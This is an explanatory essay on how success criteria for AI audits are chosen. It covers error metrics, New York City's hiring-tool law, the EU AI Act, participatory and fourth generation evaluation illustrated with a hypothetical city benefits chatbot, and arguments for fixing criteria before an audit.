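# Stakeholder-negotiated success criteria in evaluating deployed AI systems

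## What an AI audit measures against, and who usually decides

An AI audit is a documented examination of an AI system that judges how far the system meets stated criteria. Companies and public bodies use AI to screen job applicants, score borrowers, pick out benefit claims for investigation and answer questions from the public. An audit is one way for outsiders to find out whether such a system does its job without doing harm. The verdict depends on the criteria as well as on the system. Usually a developer, an auditor, a lawmaker or a standards committee chooses the criteria. With stakeholder-negotiated criteria, the affected parties instead work out between them what would count as success. A stakeholder is anyone with something to gain or lose from the system, including people who never use it. Stakeholders include the operator, which is the company or public body that runs the system,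 and decision subjects, who are the people about whom the system makes or informs decisions.

*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of an audit from ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems. Under that definition, an audit is an independent and documented process for determining "the extent to which the audit criteria are fulfilled". This assumes that criteria exist, as they do in aviation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how outside auditors in aviation follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and how a requirement on the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft. AI auditing is much less settled. The same paper reviews 58 works, found through a November 2024 search, on audits that extend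 beyond the model to the surrounding system, and 65.5% of them proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system's properties. An auditor verifying a developer's statement about the computing power it used in training needs no criterion of success, because the statement is either true or false. The dispute over who chooses the criteria concerns evaluation, where an auditor has to say whether a system is good enough.

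### Four choices inside one criterion

A criterion states what the system must do or avoid to count as successful, and includes a metric and a threshold that make it testable. Suppose a city uses software to pick benefit claims for investigation, and a claimant tells the auditor that the software should not hound honest people. Someone must make four choices before the auditor can test that statement and reach a verdict.

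One decision is whether to take up the concern at all. The finance department wants the software to recover money, and caseworkers want fewer pointless files. An audit that covers only those wishes will produce no findings about hounding.

Next, someone has to choose a concept to represent the concern. An investigation can mean a demand for bank statements, a summons to a meeting or a visit to the claimant's home. One workable definition might be that the software hounds an honest person whenever it sends a claim to an investigator and the claim turns out to be in order. This definition is testable but narrower than the complaint, because it ignores how the investigator behaves. It also excludes a claimant who made an honest mistake on the form, since her claim is not in order. She may well reject the definition for that reason, and she can do so without using statistics.

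The metric is the quantity the auditor measures, such as the number of wrongly flagged claims or their proportion of a specified total. Choosing a metric includes choosing the cases on which to compute it, because a sample with few claimants from some group can hide what happens to that group.

The threshold is the metric value at which the verdict changes from pass to fail. One way to set it is to compare the software with the people who did the job before. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that this still requires deciding whether the software should match the average human or the best one, and whether it must do so for every subgroup or only overall. In their account, setting a threshold means deciding how much harm is tolerable.

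In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a broad concept, its explicit definition, the instrument that measures it and the resulting measurements. To measure how often a chatbot demeans social groups, for example, someone must first choose the groups and define demeaning text through observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. They argue that when developers skip the explicit definition, outsiders can find the developers' choices about what to measure only by examining the instrument, which few people without technical training can read. A written definition lets users, policymakers and members of marginalised communities dispute those choices.

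### Counting the errors

In this kind of testing, a "positive" is any case the system flags, whether or not the outcome is good for anyone. Here is an invented result for 100 benefit claims from one neighbourhood, after investigators have checked every claim.

| | Claim was faulty | Claim was in order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it | 16 true positives (TP) | 24 false positives (FP) | 40 |
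| Software did not flag it | 4 false negatives (FN) | 56 true negatives (TN) | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 24 false positives are the people whom the claimant had in mind. How bad the figure looks depends on the number underneath it.

| Measure | In words | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Of all claims, the part the software flagged | (TP + FP) / total | 40% |
| False positive rate | Of the claims in order, the part the software flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 24/80 = 30% |
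| False discovery rate | Of the flagged claims, the part that was in order | FP / (FP + TP) | 24/40 = 60% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | Of all claims, the part the software flagged wrongly | FP / total | 24% |

An honest claimant who wants to know her chance of a needless investigation should look at the false positive rate. An investigator cares about the false discovery rate, which is the chance that visiting a flagged claimant is a waste of time. The share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged describes the burden on a neighbourhood. The false discovery rate is easier to obtain than the false positive rate, because investigators learn it from the files they open anyway, whereas the false positive rate requires somebody to check claims that the software did not flag.

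Accuracy, the proportion of correct calls, is a poor guide here. The software in the table is right 72 times in 100, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 80 times in 100 and catch nobody. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

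The choice of metric matters most when the auditor compares groups. A second neighbourhood might also have 100 claims, 50 of them faulty. The software flags 40 of the faulty claims and 15 of the 50 that are in order. Its false positive rate is 30% in both neighbourhoods, so it treats them alike by that measure. The first neighbourhood fares worse on the false discovery rate (60% against 27%) and on false positives as a share of all claims (24% against 15%). The second fares worse on the share of claims flagged (55% against 40%).

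This follows from arithmetic, not a defect in the software. False positives as a share of a group equal the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group's claims that are in order. At a 30% false positive rate, the share is 24% in a group where 80% of claims are in order and 15% in a group where 50% are. If two groups differ in that proportion, equal false positive rates guarantee unequal shares, unless the software produces no false positives. Someone has to decide which inequality matters. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation of a real system of this type, uses the same four measures and finds that one model can count as fair or unfair depending on which measure the city picks.

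### Who makes the choices now

Lawmakers tend to make some of the four choices and leave the rest open. New York City goes further than most. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit and candidates have been notified, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains. The city chose both the concern, discrimination in hiring, and the metric. An independent auditor must calculate the tool's selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by that of the most selected category to get an impact ratio. The law sets no binding threshold, so an employer need not stop using a tool even if the audit seems to show a disparate impact on some group, according to JD Supra's *New York City Issues New Guidance Regarding Artificial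 Intelligence Law*.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves more to the developer. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, providers, the companies that develop such systems and put them on the market, will have to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Article 9* also requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the Act does not supply these. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe a metric for a given context, and that there is no agreed threshold. Providers must justify their metrics in writing, and in most cases they may then assess their own compliance. A developer can thus choose the metric, set the threshold and declare that the system complies, subject to later checks by market authorities.

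Standards bodies might have filled the gap. In Europe, a joint committee of two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its members as experts from industry, society and academia who apply through their national standards bodies. A system that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal counts as compliant unless the authorities show otherwise. The first standard written for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records, so the process does not entirely exclude the public interest. But EN 18286 covers how a provider manages quality. A separate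 standard, still in draft at the start of 2026, is to cover accuracy, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to prescribe procedure and leave the value choices to providers.

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) report in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* that experts testing for fairness often choose a metric because a law or their organisation's habits point to it. A common practice is to accept a system if the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes is above 0.8.

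Auditors hired to assess the most capable general-purpose AI systems have limited freedom. According to Brundage and colleagues, they work under individually drafted contracts, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of only validating the company's. Their proposal would still have auditors assess a company partly against its own stated safety policy, alongside regulation and industry best practice.

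Ordinary auditing also involves negotiation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable" that involves negotiating which procedures and knowledge count as legitimate. This negotiation happens mostly among professionals, and who takes part matters because people want different things from AI. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) cites research by Jakesch and colleagues in which AI practitioners' priorities differed from those of the wider population.

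### Informants, judges and authors

Many developers and researchers already consult the public about AI systems, but "participation" can mean very different amounts of influence. In a participatory audit, people without AI training help choose what the auditor examines, how to measure it, or what counts as a pass. It helps to ask which of these choices they actually make.

An informant supplies evidence or raises a concern. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 ordinary users spent three weeks looking for and reporting harmful behaviour in generative AI, and industry practitioners then reviewed their reports. Such reports can reveal harms that developers had not thought to test for, but they do not determine how many harmful outputs would make a model fail.

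A judge answers a question that someone else has framed. *WeAudit* also recruited 84 crowdworkers to verify the users' reports. Luo and colleagues describe earlier fairness studies in which people relabelled individual predictions or picked the model whose results they preferred, and researchers then inferred a metric from their answers. Some studies let people choose a metric from a list, which is closer to real control, but experts still wrote the list, and people whose idea of fairness is not on it can only pick the nearest item.

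Whoever designs an audit chooses the concept to measure, the metric and the threshold for failure. Luo and colleagues asked 18 people without AI training what fairness meant to them in a credit-rating system. Each participant then chose which facts about applicants mattered, built or selected a metric, and set the level of unfairness beyond which the system would fail.

In stakeholder negotiation, stakeholders write the success criteria themselves. Luo's participants did this too, but stakeholders who negotiate must also arrive at criteria that people with other interests will accept. Recent guidance does not ask for this. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) counts people who live with a system's failures as stakeholders, but leaves each audit to state how much involvement they need. The people it calls for when the acceptance criteria are being decided are technical,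 legal, organisational and domain experts.

There are three main positions on whether affected people should help set the criteria for an AI audit. Supporters of negotiation draw on constructivist evaluation, the method Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln set out in 1989, and hold that the affected parties should negotiate both the criteria and the verdict. Defenders of fixed criteria reply that a test means little unless its pass mark is set before the test begins and no one with a stake in the result can change it. A third group accepts the aim of negotiation but doubts that it can be achieved where the operator controls the data, the budget and the decision to switch the system off. They expect talks under those conditions to give the operator legitimacy and change little else.

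Much of this disagreement is about questions that evidence can inform, such as whether people without AI training can write criteria that an auditor can test, whether claimants and fraud investigators can agree on a criterion, and whether an operator will ignore what they agree. A method that suits a benefits system with a single purpose may also fail for a chatbot that millions of people use for unrelated things. The positions also differ on cases where a negotiated criterion conflicts with a fixed safety limit, which is a threshold that a law, a standard or the developer sets before the audit and that the parties may not loosen.

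## The case for letting affected people negotiate the criteria

An auditor can count the claimants a system wrongly flags, but someone still has to decide how many are too many, and whoever decides usually has something to gain or lose. If the operator decides alone, the audit will mostly measure whether the operator got what it wanted. Supporters of negotiation conclude that the people who bear the consequences should share in the decision rather than only comment on it.

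Egon Guba, of Indiana University, and Yvonna Lincoln, of Texas A&M University, developed this idea into a full method in their 1989 book *Fourth Generation Evaluation*. They wrote for people who evaluate programmes and organisations, not AI systems. Their *Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation* (2001) condenses the book into a working procedure.

### Stake's responsive evaluation

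Much of the method goes back to Robert Stake, who evaluated school programmes at the University of Illinois. In *Program Evaluation, Particularly Responsive Evaluation* (1975), Stake complained that most evaluators relied too heavily on "preconceived notions of success". In their approach, which he called preordinate, the evaluator states the goals at the start, adopts the standards of the programme's staff and builds tests to match. A responsive evaluator spends time with the programme first, then chooses questions based on what worries or pleases the people in and around it. She reports success and failure as people with different values see them.

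Stake estimates that a preordinate evaluator spends 5% of their time observing the programme and 65% preparing instruments, administering tests and processing the data. A responsive evaluator spends 30% on observation and 20% on instruments, tests and data. The responsive evaluator also spends 15% gathering people's judgments, while the preordinate evaluator spends no time on this.

When Stake and his colleagues evaluated an institute for students in Minneapolis and St Paul, they asked, among other things, why so few students stayed for the afternoon. They would have been unlikely to ask this if they had worked from a list of objectives. They ended their report with a page of the most favourable claims that anyone could reasonably make for the institute and a page of the most damaging charges, and left readers to choose between them. Stake came to think that each side should also have written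 a reply to the other.

Stake told evaluators to listen widely but to choose the criteria themselves. Jennifer Greene, a former president of the American Evaluation Association, describes how Guba took up Stake's ideas and, with Lincoln, gave the evaluator the new job of helping stakeholders negotiate their differences. Later writers on responsive evaluation drew on both sources. Abma (2005) proposes taking criteria from the issues that managers, practitioners, communities and target groups raise, as well as from policymakers' goals.

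Stake still thought preordinate evaluation was the better choice when people need to know whether a programme has reached certain goals or kept certain promises, and he expected its measurements to be more objective and reliable. Many AI audits concern such promises. For example, a supplier tells a city that its chatbot gives correct advice, and the city wants to know whether it does.

### What was wrong with the first three generations

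Guba and Lincoln divide the history of evaluation into four generations: measurement, description, judgment and negotiation. A first-generation evaluator of a chatbot would score its answers on a test. A second-generation evaluator would describe how it works and how far it does what its makers intended, and a third-generation evaluator would also judge whether that is good enough. A fourth-generation evaluator would run a negotiation among the stakeholders instead of acting as the judge.

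They find three faults in the earlier generations. One is managerialism, by which they mean that evaluation favours the view of whoever commissions it and shields managers from blame. Stake knew many evaluators who, consciously or not, concentrated on the issues most likely to show a programme succeeding, and he admitted that he often did so himself. A city that commissions an audit of its chatbot may ask about the cost of each enquiry but never about its own decision to close the advice desk.

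They also accuse earlier evaluators of failing to accommodate plural values. This seems to be their best point about AI. An auditor who compares two neighbourhoods only by false positive rate, and not by the share of all claims wrongly flagged, has favoured some values over others, even if she didn't notice. But the accusation is too sweeping as a historical claim. i2Insights' *What transdisciplinary researchers should know about evaluation* (2022) dates the third generation from the end of the 1960s and describes its evaluators as already questioning official goals, bringing in alternative values and doubting that evaluation could be neutral. Those evaluators did, however, keep the final judgement for themselves.

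The remaining complaint is that evaluators were too committed to a single scientific paradigm, positivism, which treats findings as facts about a reality independent of the observer. This complaint supports negotiation less than the other two do, because someone can regard a chatbot's error rate as a plain fact and still think claimants should help decide how much error is acceptable.

### The procedure, tried on a city's chatbot

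Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions about housing and disability benefits. The chatbot does not decide claims, but if it wrongly tells a resident that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and the benefits office will not know that it missed an eligible applicant.

The evaluator and the city begin with a contract. It names the sponsor, because the other parties are entitled to know about the sponsor's power and interests. It guarantees access to records, including the chatbot's conversation logs as far as privacy law allows. It also states that the design of the evaluation will change along the way. Guba and Lincoln expect clients to assume the design will stay fixed, and a city's procurement office certainly would.

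The evaluator then looks for stakeholders, both beneficiaries and "victims", and keeps looking throughout the evaluation. People who like the chatbot are easy to find because they use it. The victims might include residents who never applied, people who cannot read the language it answers in, and call-centre staff whose work it takes over. Some of them will refuse to take part, perhaps because they fear retaliation. A claimant, for example, may worry about what the benefits office will do with her complaint. The evaluator then has to work out her likely position from other sources, such as appeal files and welfare-rights advisers.

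The circles come next, each with 10 to 12 members from a single stakeholder group. Members describe the chatbot as they see it and raise claims (points in its favour), concerns (points against it) and issues (points on which reasonable people differ). In the claimants' circle, a claim might be that the chatbot answers at midnight, when the desk is shut, and a concern might be that it sounds just as sure when it is wrong. Sensible claimants will disagree about whether it should attempt hard questions or pass them to a caseworker, so that is an issue. The evaluator also contributes documents, observations and an opinion, but the opinion carries no special weight.

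When a circle agrees on something, the evaluator saves it for the report. Claimants might agree at once, for example, that the chatbot should name the rule behind each answer. The members then rank whatever they still dispute, since there won't be enough time or money to look into all of it. Guba and Lincoln insist that stakeholders have a say in the ranking, because it could otherwise be used to disempower some of them. An evaluator who ranked alone could put the awkward items last.

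Guba and Lincoln hold that only new information, or a better grasp of it, can narrow the remaining disagreements, so the evaluator gathers information and trains people to use it. A welfare lawyer could mark a sample of logged answers. The city could disclose how many conversations end with a call to the desk, and the evaluator could show claimants how the choice of sample affects an error rate. Metrics would be introduced at this stage. Guba and Lincoln allow quantitative methods, but they don't explain how to turn a grievance into a metric, and the circles would have to work out thresholds themselves. They also seem to expect too much from information, since a finance officer and a claimant can agree on every number and still want different things.

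Each circle now chooses representatives for a new circle drawn from all the groups, which repeats the whole cycle. The claimants' representatives might want the chatbot to pass every doubtful question to a caseworker, while the caseworkers' representatives might point to the queue they already have. If the marked sample shows that most serious mistakes concern savings and shared housing, the two sides might settle for passing on only those questions, which an auditor could check. They would also need to agree on how many missed handovers to tolerate, which may be harder. Guba and Lincoln think it "virtually certain" that some items will stay unresolved.

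The evaluator writes up the outcome as one or more case studies, each in a form that a particular group can follow, and passes judgment only where the relevant stakeholders agree. A city council that pays for an evaluation to help it decide whether to renew the chatbot's contract could therefore receive no verdict if the stakeholders disagree.

After the report, the process starts again with the issues that remain unresolved. Guba and Lincoln say that constructivist evaluations "are never completed; they pause". This suits a chatbot rather well, though it may sound like a nuisance for a school programme. The chatbot's supplier can replace the underlying model and lawmakers can change the benefit rules, and either change may make last year's findings useless.

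### Conditions of entry and tests of quality

Everyone who joins must accept six conditions: to act with integrity, have a minimal competence to communicate, share power, consider change, reconsider their own values, and give the necessary time and energy. Guba and Lincoln acknowledge that the competence condition may exclude children, people with intellectual disabilities and people with psychosis. Some people who ask a chatbot about disability benefits would fall into these groups. The evaluator may have to arrange representatives for them, which Guba and Lincoln allow, but a representative's account of a disabled claimant's concerns is still second-hand.

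The required willingness to share power is a bigger problem. A city that sincerely accepts this condition has probably been listening to claimants already. Claimants need negotiation more in a city that does not accept it, but the method gives them no way to force one. Such a city could also sign the contract and carry on as before; Guba and Lincoln note that people sometimes make false commitments. Critics who expect participation to end in capture can cite this problem. Rodwell describes a similar limit in *Constructivist research*. She thinks evaluation of this kind most benefits programmes that can support mutual respect among all the groups and act on what the evaluation prompts.

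Guba and Lincoln also propose five authenticity criteria for judging the evaluation itself. These criteria follow from the method's own premises. The right-hand column applies them to the chatbot.

| Criterion | What it asks | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Did the evaluation take every competing account into consideration? | The report covers residents whom the chatbot put off applying |
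| Ontological authenticity | Are people's own views better informed than before? | Claimants can explain where the error rate comes from |
| Educative authenticity | Do people understand the other parties better, even if they are no more tolerant of them? | Caseworkers can state the claimants' objections accurately |
| Catalytic authenticity | Did the evaluation lead to action? | The city changes which questions the chatbot passes on |
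| Tactical authenticity | Do the participants have the power to act? | Claimants can get the chatbot taken off a topic it handles badly |

The last two criteria require more than most AI audits do. Under Guba and Lincoln's criteria, an evaluation that changes nothing has largely failed, but New York City's hiring law, for example, lets an employer keep using a tool after a poor audit result.

However, none of the five criteria measures whether the chatbot's advice is right. Guba and Lincoln's separate set of "parallel" criteria, modelled on validity, reliability and objectivity, comes closer. The evaluator repeatedly asks stakeholders whether they recognise the interpretations, and an outside auditor inspects the records and traces each assertion to its source. But Guba and Lincoln consider this set less than fully adequate because it resembles positivism too closely. They also refuse to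 have their work judged by the evaluation profession's usual standards, which they say belong to a different paradigm. This position is convenient for them because it rules out most outside criticism in advance.

### Does the method need relativism?

Guba and Lincoln base the procedure on the view that there can be no objective truth, because the interpretations, or "constructions", that people produce to make sense of their experience rest on no foundational reality. In their view, what people assert to be true depends on the information they have and how well they can handle it. If they are right, an evaluator cannot settle a dispute by checking each side's account against the facts. She can only bring the accounts together, expose them to criticism and see whether people revise them. Guba and Lincoln call this process "hermeneutic-dialectic" because it uncovers what each party means (hermeneutic)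 and then makes the parties confront their differences (dialectic).

All the circles could agree that the chatbot's advice is sound even if it had been misstating the savings limit for housing benefit for months. Claimants might trust it, caseworkers might never meet the people it turned away, and the city might like the lower call volume. A relativist can say that this consensus is poorly informed and that the circles would abandon it if they knew more. But what they don't know is the limit in the regulations, which stays the same whatever they believe. People invented that limit, so in that sense it is a construction, but an auditor can still look it up.

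Guba and Lincoln deny that their relativism means "anything goes". They say a good construction has to fit, work, be relevant and be open to change. By "work" they mean that it explains what happens, and it is hard to see how to apply that test without assuming that something happens independently of the explanation. Their defence of the procedure has the same difficulty. They argue that constant challenge from many sides leaves little room for errors to go unnoticed and makes deliberate deception hard to keep up. This is a sensible argument, but it assumes that there are errors to notice. These passages support the charge made in 1995 by Heap, a critic of the method, that they preach relativism but practise something else.

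The charge weakens the philosophy more than the procedure. Justifying negotiation requires only the claim that no fact settles how much harm is tolerable or whose convenience comes first. That claim doesn't make the savings limit negotiable. Stake, whose approach Guba and Lincoln built on, thought that evaluators could reduce subjectivity by repeating observations and defining ambiguous terms. House (2001), in *Responsive evaluation (and its influence on deliberative democratic evaluation)*, credits Stake with a liberating case for representing stakeholders but faults him for insisting that evaluative claims are subjective. So one can support including claimants in the negotiation without believing that the group's agreement determines what is true about the chatbot.

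Rejecting the relativism does have a drawback. If facts are not open to negotiation, someone has to decide which claims count as facts, and the operator will be tempted to include a number it favours. Suppose the city presents it as a fact that the chatbot is 95% accurate. That figure depends on which questions the city sampled and who marked the answers, so claimants should be able to challenge it. Guba and Lincoln's suspicion of hard data is useful here even to people who reject their reasons for it.

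Guba and Lincoln's warning against mixing paradigms also depends on relativism. They allow an evaluator to use numbers, but not to combine scientific and constructivist assumptions in one study, which may produce "nonsense approaches and conclusions". They say findings from a positivist study have a "hard and fast character" that they do not deserve. An AI audit with negotiated criteria would almost have to break this rule. The parties would negotiate a threshold, a tester would measure the system against it, and everyone would treat the result as a pass or a fail. This procedure is confused if Guba and Lincoln are right about reality, but it is a reasonable division of labour if only the values are open to negotiation.

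Laughlin and Broadbent, who joined the debate in 1996, considered the method necessary but not sufficient. For the chatbot, that could mean keeping the circles, adding a marked test set run by a tester none of the parties employs, and treating the result as a finding of fact. Guba and Lincoln could accept the test set, but not the treatment of its result as fact. The case for such a compromise is partly practical, because evaluators who must insist on strict entry conditions and may not combine the method with conventional assumptions will find few places to use it.

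### What happened when people tried it

Few evaluators have used fourth generation evaluation. Lay and Papadopoulos (2007), in *An exploration of fourth generation evaluation in practice*, found that evaluators still rarely preferred it to the conventional scientific approach, almost two decades after the book appeared. Gisele Tchamba, in *Theories of Eval TIG Week*, calls it "often misunderstood and seldom used". She values its rigour, but she applied it by collecting data from nine physician assistants about the health effects of moderate drinking. A study of one profession does not test whether opposed groups can agree. Cowie and Janes (2011), in *Hip deep in the 'messy lowland'*, likewise used claims, concerns and issues with hospital clinicians.

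In *Examining fourth generation evaluation*, Huebner and Betts (1999) came closer to the full design with a trial in youth development. They observed that most of the debate about the method concerned hypothetical problems, and they applied it at the start of a collaboration between a university and a community. The method brought in several stakeholder groups, exposed people to one another's perspectives and won early support for later programmes. However, they had difficulty deciding who counted as a stakeholder and showing that the process had educated or empowered anyone. The second difficulty is serious because the authenticity criteria are supposed to detect education and empowerment.

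*A constructivist approach to evaluation methodology* (Huebner, 1995), a doctoral thesis supervised by Betts, gives details of what appears to be the same trial. Ten men and ten women took part, in four groups: teenagers, parents, school staff and community members. They agreed that positive youth development means helping young people to become competent and to acquire the attitudes and qualities that go with resilience. Their agreement is not surprising, because they were discussing a concept and none of them stood to lose money or a job over the answer. With 20 people in four groups, the circles were also only about half the size that Guba and Lincoln recommend. The trial suggests that people from different walks of life can reach a shared definition, but it gives much less reason to think that a claimant and a finance department could.

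Guba and Lincoln call their method highly labour-intensive and often adversarial, and say evaluators can only guess at its budget in advance. The chatbot might need separate circles for its users, residents who cannot use it, caseworkers, call-centre staff, the finance department and the supplier. That would involve 60 to 72 people before the representatives first meet. The evaluator must also be both advocate and educator, and Guba and Lincoln admit that these roles can conflict.

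They also deny that an evaluation can yield reliable generalisations or solutions that work everywhere. Readers of a report must judge whether their situation is similar enough for the findings to be worth trying. So if a supplier sells the same chatbot to 40 cities, the other 39 can learn from the first city's criteria but cannot simply adopt them. A supplier will see this as prohibitively expensive. Supporters can answer that the cities have different benefit rules, claimants and alternatives to the chatbot, and that a single certificate would conceal these differences.

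### Evaluation theory reaches AI

Researchers have recently begun to apply evaluation theory to AI, though seldom in Guba and Lincoln's full version. Caroline Gans Combe's article *Beyond technical adequacy*, published online in *Evaluation* in December 2025, draws on three related approaches. Developmental evaluation lets criteria change as a project develops, realist evaluation examines what works for whom and under what circumstances, and empowerment evaluation trains communities to evaluate for themselves. Gans Combe studied the AI projects of 12 organisations in an international mentoring programme, interviewing 18 participants and observing 96 hours of mentoring sessions.

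A European company's knowledge-management system reached 97% technical accuracy but 34% stakeholder satisfaction. Over six months, the company expanded its criteria from two, accuracy and speed, to nine. A South Asian team building a sign-language avatar made deaf people co-evaluators, and they raised issues with dialect, gesture and emotional expression that technical tests had missed. The team also learned that the avatar signed like someone from the city, which risked making rural signers feel excluded. Urban signers accounted for 78% of the training data.

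These cases support the claim that affected people notice failures that an accuracy score hides, but they provide less evidence about negotiation. Adding criteria is easier than settling conflicts between them, and a list of nine can seem consistent until two of them clash. The organisations had volunteered for a programme on responsible AI, and the interviewees were project leaders, technical staff and other organisational stakeholders. An East Asian logistics company came closest to Guba and Lincoln's cross-group circle when it sought consensus among drivers, dispatchers and community representatives over route-planning software. The company then rejected technically superior algorithms that would have disadvantaged some groups of drivers. A negotiated value overrode a performance measure in this case, although *Beyond technical adequacy* quotes only the implementation manager about it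 and none of the drivers.

Recent work borrows different parts of the tradition. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on generative AI, draws on its constructivist philosophy to argue that nobody can understand AI systems apart from the social worlds that produce and use them. It treats benchmarks as designed instruments with social consequences. *CIRCLE* (2026) is more practical. It turns stakeholders' claims into defined concepts, which evaluation teams then develop into scenarios and test protocols with help from ethics, legal and privacy experts. Guba and Lincoln gave their circles no guidance on how to make a concern testable, and this process fills that gap.

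*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) also ties evaluation criteria to concepts that stakeholders define. It is meant to help an organisation decide whether and how to deploy a system, and its stakeholders are mainly the people making that decision. For the city's chatbot, those would be the managers considering buying it. If someone found the resident who gave up on her claim, she could raise a concern, but the managers would still decide whether the chatbot was good enough.

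## The case for fixing the criteria before the audit

Suppose the city's claimants, caseworkers and managers agree on how many wrong answers to tolerate from the chatbot. Defenders of fixed criteria would still object if the parties could renegotiate that number after seeing the results, because the verdict would then mostly reflect who bargained best. They think a fixed number is safer for claimants with no lawyer and little free time, because it applies whether or not those claimants show up to defend it.

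They have at least five arguments for this, and some are much better than others.

### Comparing systems and years

If each city negotiates its own criteria, a buyer can't tell which chatbot is better, and a regulator can't tell whether this year's version has improved on the last. Fixed criteria are supposed to make both comparisons possible.

The four-fifths ratio is an old example from discrimination practice. Four US federal agencies adopted it in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines use the same impact ratio as New York City's hiring law (each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate), but add a threshold of 0.8. A ratio below that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer must justify by showing that the selection procedure relates to the job. If a screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100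 women, the ratio is 0.76, which is below the threshold. Passing three more women would raise it to 0.82, which is above the threshold.

The calculation is easy and works the same way for every employer, but it is crude because it ignores sample size. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, and selecting one more woman would raise it to the 0.8 threshold. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio passes at 0.82, although chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 900 people. The Guidelines let officials depart from the ratio in both cases, so even this rule leaves room for judgment.

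DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that New York City's law requires employers to repeat the audit every year and post the results. This should give the public many comparable figures, but the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller criticised the city's handling of complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The city's own department had found one. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Even with a uniform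 metric, job applicants can't compare tools if they never see the results.

In *Realistic Evaluation*, Pawson and Tilley (1997) raise a related objection to Guba and Lincoln's method. They argue that constructivists concentrate on how participants see a programme and so overlook the institutions and social structures that constrain those participants whatever they think. For the chatbot, these would include the closed advice desk and the length of the caseworkers' queue. Pawson and Tilley also want evaluators to build on one another's findings, whereas Guba and Lincoln deny that findings generalise reliably.

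However, Pawson and Tilley's position is hard to reconcile with using one score for every city. They also reject conventional experimental evaluation, because it strips out context. In their model, as TASO's *Realist evaluation* summarises it, "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts". A chatbot with a given error rate may do little harm in a city where residents can still see an adviser, and much more where they can't. An evaluator who follows Pawson and Tilley would want to know what produces the harm, and for whom, before comparing the two cities' scores. Even with a complete explanation, the evaluator would still have to decide how many lost claims are too many. *The Uncritical Realism of Realist Evaluation*, a reply to Pawson, argues that evaluators should make their values explicit.

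Comparability is a good reason to fix the metric, at least for systems that do the same job in similar places. It is a weaker reason to fix the threshold, since two cities can measure errors the same way and still tolerate different numbers of them.

### Rights that a local agreement cannot trade

The circles might also agree to something they have no right to agree to. For example, the claimants' representatives might accept a deal in which the software that picks benefit claims for investigation checks one poor district twice as often and everyone else less. They might accept it because most of them live outside that district and everyone in the negotiation gains.

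The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974). Harrell Alexander, a Black factory worker, said his employer had fired him because of his race. He lost an arbitration under his union's contract, but the Court still let him sue. It reasoned that a union may bargain away its members' right to strike, which they hold collectively, but not an individual member's right to equal treatment.

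Supporters of negotiation can reply that Guba and Lincoln's method requires agreement, not a majority, so a claimant from the poor district could block the deal. That helps only if the evaluator finds her and she holds out against everyone else. The objection to negotiation seems right when bargains are made at the expense of absent people, but weaker when those people are present and can refuse.

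Rights also seldom come with a numerical threshold. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must add any risks that emerge after release and take measures until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. No local agreement can release the provider from these duties, but the Act doesn't define how much remaining risk is acceptable.

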